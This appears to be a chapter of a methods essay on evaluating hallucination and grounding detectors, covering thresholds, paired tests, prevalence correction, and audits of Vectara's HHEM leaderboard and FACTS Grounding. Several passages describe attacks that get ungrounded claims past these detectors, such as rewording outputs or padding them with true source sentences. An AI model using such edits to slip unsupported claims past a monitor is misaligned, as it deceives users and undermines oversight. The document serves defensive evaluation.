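The threshold has to stay the same for the clean and the attacked test. Take the support chats from the earlier example of thresholds across domains, where a threshold of 1 gives a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of 16%. An edit then lowers every score by 1:

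| Outputs | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 16% | 16% |
| Edited | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| Edited | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| Original | 0 | 2% | 50% |

An evaluator who chooses a new threshold for the edited outputs gets the results in the third row and concludes that the edit is harmless. In use, however, the detector has no information about which outputs someone has edited. Applying the new threshold to every output would flag half of the ordinary grounded ones. Computing AUROC separately for each set can also hide the problem, since it is 0.92 in both.

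Chen and colleagues chose thresholds on their test data partly because the share of ungrounded answers differed between their validation and test sets. Choosing thresholds this way separately for clean and attacked test sets would remove part of the attack's effect from the results.

Combining misses and false alarms can hide as much as moving the threshold. The 100 invented outputs divide as follows:

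| | Errors before | Errors after | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ungrounded | 12 misses (24%) | 29 misses (58%) | 18 / 38 = 47% |
| 50 grounded | 8 false alarms (16%) | 6 false alarms (12%) | 2 / 42 = 5% |

The overall attack success rate of 25% describes neither group, and it depends on the proportion of outputs that are grounded. With four times as many grounded outputs and the same behaviour in each group, the overall rate would be 26/206, or 13%, but an attacker trying to get invented claims past the detector would succeed just as often.

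### Small samples

Most groups in the AdvERSEM test have only 20 claims. On claims with words such as "hardly", GPT-4o was right on 12 of 20 and the adversarially trained GPT-4o mini on 16 of 20. The Wilson interval shows how uncertain such a result is. For an observed share p̂ of n cases, its two ends are

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. This gives 0.39 to 0.78 for 12 of 20, and 0.58 to 0.92 for 16 of 20. The more familiar formula, p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails at the extremes. For 0 failures in 20 cases, it gives an interval of zero width, while the Wilson interval runs from 0 to 16%.

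The two intervals overlap, but because both models judged the same 20 claims, they should be compared with a paired test, which uses only the claims that exactly one model got right. If the models were equally good, each of these claims would be equally likely to favour either one. The evidence for a difference is strongest if the higher-scoring model was right on all 12 claims that the other got right and on four more. The probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction is then 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, so these 20 claims cannot establish a difference at the usual 5% level. That would take at least six claims that only one model got right, even if all of them favoured the same model.

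The same test can compare one detector's verdicts before and after an edit. In the invented set, 20 verdicts changed from right to wrong and 5 from wrong to right. If the edit had no overall effect, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be 0.004. Treating the two accuracies as coming from separate sets of outputs gives about 0.02, which understates the evidence. The paired 95% interval for the 15-point drop in accuracy runs from about 6 to 24 points.

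Several edits of the same claim also provide less information than the same number of edits of different claims. Dhole and colleagues made their 200 test claims from 20 originals. If a detector misunderstands an original claim, it may fail on many of the ten versions. A rough correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of edits per claim and ρ is the correlation between results on edits of the same claim. With m = 10 and an assumed correlation of 0.3, the 200 claims provide about as much information as 54 independent ones. The margin of error for an accuracy of 80% grows from about 5.5 to 10.7 points.

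A cluster bootstrap avoids guessing the correlation. It draws whole groups at random with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) draws 10,000 such samples from 82 scientific papers, keeping all of each paper's comparisons together. For edited claims, the group is the original claim with all its edits. When several claims share a source, it is better to group by source.

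A detector with no failures in a test may still have a true failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper 95% bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. No failures in 100 cases are therefore compatible with a rate of up to 3%, and showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 cases with no failures. The bound applies only to further edits of the same kind, not to other attacks.

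### Prevalence and precision

Precision depends on prevalence as well as the error rates. For the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet judge on RAGTruth's questions, Chen and colleagues report a precision of 0.482, a recall of 0.856 and an accuracy of 0.806. These three numbers determine the prevalence and the false-alarm rate.

Let π be the prevalence. The judge correctly flags 0.856π of all outputs. Because 48.2% of its flags are right, its false alarms make up 0.856π × (0.518 / 0.482), or 0.920π, of all outputs. Its misses make up another 0.144π. The two kinds of error together account for the 19.4% of verdicts that are wrong:

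0.920π + 0.144π = 0.194

The prevalence is therefore 0.182. The false-alarm rate, which is false alarms divided by grounded outputs, is 0.920 × 0.182 / 0.818 = 0.205. The published AUROC of 0.825 supports this, because the AUROC of a judge that gives only verdicts equals its balanced accuracy, which is 0.826 here. The paper's table of datasets lists 29.1% of RAGTruth's answers to questions as hallucinated, so hallucinations are evidently less common in the test answers than in the dataset as a whole.

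If the judge's two error rates stay the same, its results at other prevalences are:

| Prevalence | Share of outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 43% | 69% |
| 18% | 32% | 48% |
| 5% | 24% | 18% |
| 1% | 21% | 4% |
| 0% | 20.5% | 0% |

At 5% prevalence, more than four in five flags are wrong. The last row matters most to anyone who treats the flag rate as a hallucination rate, because this judge would flag about 20% of the outputs of a model that never made an ungrounded claim.

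### Correcting the flag rate

The true prevalence can be recovered from the flag rate if both error rates are known. Let q be the share of outputs flagged, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate. Flags come from both kinds of output, so

q = rπ + f(1 − π)

Solving for π gives the estimator that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

π = (q − f) / (r − f)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses it in this form for failure rates and assumes that the judge does better than random guessing, so r is greater than f. If the RAGTruth judge flags 23.8% of a new model's outputs, the estimated failure rate is (0.238 − 0.205) / (0.856 − 0.205), or about 5%.

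*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the uncorrected flag rate can be too high or too low, depending on the true prevalence. For the RAGTruth judge, false alarms and misses cancel at a prevalence of 59%. The flag rate overstates the prevalence below that point and understates it above.

The correction removes the bias but magnifies uncertainty. If n is the number of new outputs, and the error rates come from n₀ grounded and n₁ ungrounded labelled outputs, the approximate variance of the estimate is

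[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + π² r(1 − r)/n₁] / (r − f)²

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that the estimate becomes unstable when its denominator is small, which happens when a judge flags grounded outputs almost as often as ungrounded ones.

RAGTruth's test set has 900 answers to questions, about 164 of them ungrounded by the calculation above. If the judge's error rates are measured on these 900 answers and the judge is then run on 10,000 new outputs, the 95% interval around the 5% estimate is about 0.5% to 9.5%. Nine tenths of the variance comes from estimating the false-alarm rate, so labelling more grounded outputs would narrow the interval much more than running the judge on more new outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues propose using a small pilot sample to decide how many labels to collect from each class.

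Human labels on 900 randomly chosen new outputs would give a much narrower interval, about 1.4 points either side of 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues' formula implies that using those labels to correct a judge is more precise than direct labelling only if the judge is accurate enough. A judge with equal accuracy on both classes must be right at least 85% of the time at 50% prevalence, or at least 96% of the time at 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on human comparisons of chatbots was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini met the requirement on an easier benchmark. The correction is more attractive when the labels already exist and can be reused for many models.

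Reusing labels assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same. The correction still works if only the prevalence changes. A simpler method, which adds the difference between the human and judge rates in the labelled data to the new flag rate, would estimate 9.6% when the true prevalence is 5%. But the correction fails if a model's errors are subtler and the judge misses more of them. If 10% of the model's outputs are ungrounded and the RAGTruth judge catches only 60% of those, the corrected estimate is 6%.

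The estimate can also be negative. If the judge flags 19% of outputs, the formula gives −2%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such values to zero, but some outputs may be ungrounded even when the reported estimate is zero.

*Catching One in Five* (2026) studies a judge that monitors conversations with transaction agents and catches only about 20% of known problems. On one set of conversations, the judge flagged nothing, so there were no flags from which to estimate the true failure rate. In an illustration where the judge flags 10%, the true rate could be anywhere from 29% to 56%, depending on the assumed error rates. This range is rough because the judge's recall was measured on patterns of failure, while its flag rate was measured on single turns. Likewise, a grounding detector's recall on claims can't be used to correct its flag rate on whole responses.

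### Attacks and ordinary use

A correction for prevalence cannot turn a failure rate under attack into a failure rate in use. If a share w of the ungrounded outputs in use come from attackers, the miss rate is

(1 − w) × miss rate on ordinary outputs + w × miss rate on attacks

In the invented set, the detector misses 24% of ordinary ungrounded outputs and 58% of those written by attackers. The combined miss rate is 24.3% if attackers write 1% of the ungrounded outputs, and 41% if they write half. An adversarial test does not measure this share, w, which depends on who uses the system and what they gain by misleading it.

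Evaluators also select attacks that succeed. If 1% of a question's natural rewordings cause an unfaithful answer, an ordinary user has a 1% chance of getting one, while an attacker who tries 90 independent rewordings has a 60% chance of getting at least one. In one of Sharma and colleagues' successful rewordings, "the initial suspected cause" becomes "the leading theory for what triggered the 2017 Pohang earthquake". A user could easily write that, but it came from a search for wordings that fail, so it doesn't show how often users' own wordings fail. Estimating that rate would take a random sample of real questions.

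A low failure rate under attack does not guarantee that a detector will work well in ordinary use. It may handle every reworded date in a test and still make errors on tables, long documents or clinical abbreviations, because the test's edits did not include them.

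## What a published result should state

Anyone choosing a grounding detector has to rely on its developers' account of what they counted as an error, how they set the threshold and what they tested. For four of the detectors described earlier, the public documents give these basics:

| Detector | Grounded means | Training labels | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open | The source supports the text, whether or not it is true | Mostly confidential | None on the model card, 0.5 in the company's tests |
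| MiniCheck | The source supports the sentence | Claims and errors written by a language model | 0.5 unless stated otherwise |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | Defined in an appendix | Wrong answers written by a language model, and entailment data | The model answers "Yes" or "No" |
| Grounding Probes | Annotators marked no unsupported passage | 15,090 human-annotated RAGTruth responses | 0.5, the default |

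Rathmayr and colleagues say they kept the default threshold because tuning it on the test data would give an upper bound on performance. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection*, a comparison of two HHEM versions, gives no reason for using 0.5.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports that HHEM's training data included RAGTruth's training set, though the details of the data are confidential. Vectara's model card presents HHEM's RAGTruth results without mentioning this, so a reader could wrongly assume that the model wasn't trained on any of RAGTruth.

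The HHEM card and the Grounding Probes paper also differ in how much they disclose about errors:

| | HHEM-2.1-Open card | Grounding Probes paper |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | None | 0.073 to 0.088 overall, up to 0.121 on a single task |
| Results by domain | Two RAGTruth tasks and a set of older summaries | Three RAGTruth tasks, six generating models, HaluEval |
| Adversarial results | None | None in the main text |
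| Intervals | None | 95% intervals for the main results |
| Inputs not processed | None listed, length "unlimited" | Text beyond 4,096 tokens cut off, which affected no RAGTruth test input |

The response comes last in the probe's input, so cutting off the end of the input removes part of the text the probe is supposed to judge. A user with long sources would need separate results for long sources.

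Rathmayr and colleagues also report scoring about 944 configurations on their test data. They repeatedly chose the best configuration on a random half of that data and tested it on the other half, and from this they estimate that the selection added 0.002 to AUROC and 0.007 to F1. They report that the best probe's F1 falls from 0.763 to about 0.40 on the two generating models whose outputs were ungrounded only about 10% of the time.

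A published result should include confidence intervals, because without them a tie can look like a win. Vectara claims that HHEM-2.1-Open outperforms GPT-4 on all three benchmarks, but on RAGTruth's questions its lead in balanced accuracy is 0.17 points. The reported percentages are consistent with 160 ungrounded and 740 grounded answers. Those counts would mean that HHEM correctly flagged 87 ungrounded answers and wrongly flagged 43 grounded ones, while GPT-4 correctly flagged 91 and wrongly flagged 64. Each balanced accuracy then has a 95% interval of about 4 points either way, so the test can't show which detector is better.

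Publishing several measures also lets readers catch mistakes. The card gives an older HHEM version an F1 of 90.47% on one benchmark, but the precision and recall beside it imply 69%.

A result that claims calibration should also report a calibration error. Vectara's *HHEM v2*, a 2024 post about an earlier version, says that a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that the output is consistent with the source. Vectara fitted the scores on AggreFact's test split and RAGTruth's summaries, reported detection results on the same two benchmarks, and gave no calibration error. The results on the RAGTruth summaries are consistent with catching 22 of 204 errors. A detector with calibrated scores can still miss most errors at a given threshold, so the result should state the miss rate too.

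### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

Vectara's leaderboard ranks language models by how often they add unsupported content to summaries. Each model summarises the same articles, HHEM scores the summaries, and any summary scoring below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

The detector behind the ranking has changed several times since 2023, and the documents sometimes differ on which version was in use. Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* (2024) names HHEM-2.1, a commercial model, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, published a year later, names the open version. Vectara's model card now names HHEM-2.3.

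In November 2025, Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and changed the prompt. Hallucination rates rose sharply. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were above 10%, Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Vectara attributes the rise to the longer and harder articles.

Changing the detector could also have raised the rates. In Vectara's comparison on RAGTruth summaries, HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% of the errors at every source length, while HHEM-2.1-Open never caught more than 37.7%. If 10% of a model's summaries are ungrounded and both detectors have a 3% false-alarm rate, raising recall from 32% to 76% would raise the measured hallucination rate from 5.9% to 10.3% for the same summaries. Scoring one set of summaries with both detectors would separate the detector's effect from that of the new articles,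 but the announcement does not include that comparison.

It also reports no human check of HHEM's verdicts on the new articles. The published tests of HHEM-2.3 use RAGTruth and TofuEval, a set of summaries of interviews and meetings. On the meetings, Vectara reports a recall of 58.6% for shorter sources and 73.2% for longer ones, and the balanced accuracies imply false-alarm rates of about 2.8% and 1.2%. These error rates can be used in the correction described in the previous section:

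| Model | Published rate | Corrected, shorter-source error rates | Corrected, longer-source error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.3% | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 19.4% | 17.2% |

The ranking of these two models holds if HHEM makes similar errors on both. But the leading model's corrected rate varies by a factor of three, and models with closer scores could easily be ranked in the wrong order.

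FaithBench includes human judgments of summaries of 75 of the old articles. On these summaries, HHEM-2.1-Open's balanced accuracy was 52.6%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. FaithBench deliberately selected hard cases, so this figure understates the detector's usual performance.

FaithJudge, the judge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that is given hand-marked errors, did much better. Using o3-mini, it passed 74 of 396 ungrounded FaithBench summaries and flagged 27 of 203 grounded ones, for a balanced accuracy of 84.0%. It needs annotated summaries of each article, so using it on the 7,700 new articles would take a lot of human work.

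Vectara's leaderboard is more careful about refusals. It leaves them out of the hallucination rate but publishes each model's answer rate, so readers can see whether a model avoided difficult articles. However, Vectara doesn't state the exact rule for counting a refusal. The earlier leaderboard counted any response of five words or fewer, but the new prompt tells models to refuse with a seven-word sentence, which that rule would miss.

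### FACTS Grounding

FACTS Grounding ranks models on longer tasks, including summaries and answers to questions about a document. Its first version averaged the verdicts of three judges. *The FACTS Leaderboard* replaced them with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the prompt.

Both sets of judges were checked against human labels. The published percentages give these counts:

| Judge | Misses, first test (of 62) | False alarms, first test (of 344) | Misses, second test (of 68) | False alarms, second test (of 252) |
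|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 (45%) | 39 (11%) | 49 (72%) | 54 (21%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 (56%) | 18 (5%) | 58 (85%) | 3 (1%) |
| GPT-4o | 20 (32%) | 59 (17%) | 48 (71%) | 29 (12%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | | | 35 (51%) | 42 (17%) |
| GPT-5, old prompt | | | 49 (72%) | 18 (7%) |
| GPT-5, new prompt | | | 22 (32%) | 69 (27%) |

The three original judges missed a much larger share of errors in the second test than in the first, so their miss rates in the first test were a poor predictor of those in the second. This may be partly because Jacovi and colleagues chose the best of seven prompts for each judge using the same responses on which they reported its results. The second test may also contain subtler errors or use a different one of the original prompts.

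The new prompt mattered at least as much as the newer model. With the old prompt, GPT-5 missed as many errors as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new prompt cut GPT-5's misses from 49 to 22 but raised its false alarms from 18 to 69, much as a stricter threshold would. A published result should therefore state both the judge model and its prompt.

These false alarms limit how high a model can score. If the new judges also flag 17% and 27% of grounded responses on the leaderboard, a model that never made an error would score about 78%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best on this part of the benchmark, scored 74.2%, so much of the gap between that score and 100% may come from the judges' false alarms.

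Judges may also favour their own companies' models. Jacovi and colleagues found that models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. The new version uses judges from Google and OpenAI only, down from three companies, and the top four models all come from those two. A bias of the same size wouldn't explain the gap of almost 7 points between the fourth model and Claude 4.5 Opus in fifth place. Several other OpenAI models also scored far below Claude.

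The paper tested old and new judges on the same 320 responses, which Vectara's announcement did not do for its detectors. But the paper's table lists Gemini 2.5 Flash with the old prompt twice, with macro-F1 scores of 63.44 and 54.78, so one row must have the wrong label. The first paper has a smaller inconsistency: it gives a test size of 402, but its percentages fit 406. Printing the counts would have made both problems easier to resolve.

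### An example report

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), written mainly for image classifiers, asked researchers to state what the attacker knows and can change, adapt attacks to the defence, and report the worst result for each example across all attacks. Recent guidance, such as the correction by Lee, Zeng and colleagues described earlier, also accounts for the judge's errors.

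Here are the results for an invented detector, tested on news summaries and clinical notes. One attack rewords the output, and the other pads it with true sentences from the source. The threshold is the same in every row:

| Domain | Inputs | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | Original | 20/200 (10%) | 32/400 (8%) |
| News | Reworded | 30/200 (15%) | 48/400 (12%) |
| News | Padded | 44/200 (22%) | 28/400 (7%) |
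| Clinical | Original | 36/200 (18%) | 40/400 (10%) |
| Clinical | Reworded | 50/200 (25%) | 72/400 (18%) |
| Clinical | Padded | 116/200 (58%) | 32/400 (8%) |
| **Average** | | **25%** | **10.5%** |
| **Worst cell** | | **58%** (clinical, padded) | **18%** (clinical, reworded) |

The rest of the report explains how to read these numbers. The last column gives the wrong conclusion that a reader could draw if the entry were missing:

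| Entry | Example | Wrong conclusion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Version 2.1, fixed on 3 March 2026 | The results also apply to the version released in June. |
| Definition | Every claim needs support; calculations from the source's figures count as supported | A detector tested under a stricter rule is less accurate. |
| Labels | Two annotators per output, a third for disagreements, kappa 0.71 | Every disagreement with a label is the detector's mistake. |
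| Threshold | 0.62, chosen on 500 separate outputs for 10% false alarms | A user can get these results without setting a new threshold for each kind of input. |
| Calibration error | 0.04 on news, 0.13 on clinical notes | A score of 0.9 means the same in both domains. |
| Prevalence | 33% in the test, about 4% in use | The 85% precision on original news summaries will hold in use, where it would be about 32%. |
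| Attacker | One rewrite of each kind, no access to scores | The detector resists someone who can keep trying. |
| Validity of edits | Two people checked every label and replaced 9% of the edits | Every accepted rewrite of an error is a miss, even if the rewrite corrected the error. |
| Counts | 116/200, not just 58% | A rate from 12 outputs is as reliable as one from 200. |
| Interval | 51% to 65% for the worst miss rate | A detector that misses 55% in the same test is clearly better. |
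| Results by domain and attack | The six rows above | Performance on clinical notes is close to the average. |
| Worst cell | 58%, beside the average of 25% | No tested condition is much worse than the average. |
| Worst attack per output | 128 of 200 clinical errors passed in at least one version (64%) | Trying both edits gains an attacker nothing over padding alone. |
| Inputs not processed | 12 clinical notes, too long, excluded from the table | The detector can handle every note in the hospital's records. |

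### Cost and secrecy

A report like this covers 1,200 original outputs and 2,400 edited ones. If two people each spend three minutes on every output, checking them takes 360 hours of work, which small developers may not be able to afford. Most of that cost comes from testing several domains and attacks. Stating the version, threshold, counts and intervals takes little extra work once a test exists. A developer with a small budget could test one domain thoroughly and make no claim about the others.

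Another objection is that publication helps attackers. Someone who reads that padding defeats the detector on 58% of clinical errors knows what to try first. Developers can also train on published test items, which raises their scores without making the detector more reliable against new attacks.

Keeping a weakness secret does very little to protect an open detector. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* reports over 3.5 million downloads of HHEM by 2025, and anyone with a copy can test unlimited rewrites against it. Secrecy gives more protection to a detector behind a service that limits attempts. Even then, users need to know about the weakness at least as much as attackers do, because otherwise they will trust the detector where it fails most.

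A reasonable compromise is to publish the kinds of attack and the failure rates but withhold the test items. FACTS Grounding has 860 public prompts, which outsiders can inspect, and 859 private ones, which developers can't train on. Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions, runs the evaluations.

A lower score on the private half may indicate that a developer tuned a model to the public half, but it doesn't prove it. In Jacovi and colleagues' launch results, Claude 3.5 Haiku's average score before final adjustments was 78.3% on the public half and 72.3% on the private half, even though developers had not yet had a chance to tune to the published prompts.

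Because Vectara withholds all of its articles, developers can't train on them, but outsiders also can't check HHEM's verdicts. An independent auditor could label a random sample under a confidentiality agreement and publish only HHEM's miss and false-alarm counts.

Withheld items lose their value with repeated use because developers can submit many versions and keep whichever scores best. Evaluators therefore need to replace some items regularly. Before retiring an old detector version, they should run it and the new version on the same items. They should then develop new attacks against the new version, since the edits that worked on the old one may no longer be the most effective.

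Exact model versions and prompts help explain conflicting results. When Vectara tested GPT-4 as a judge on RAGTruth, its precision and recall were nearly the reverse of those in the RAGTruth paper. Vectara says it used the same prompt template and suspects that OpenAI updated the model between the tests. It cites a separate paper as the template's source but doesn't print the exact wording. With the full prompt and dated model version from each test, others could rerun both and check whether an update explains the reversal.
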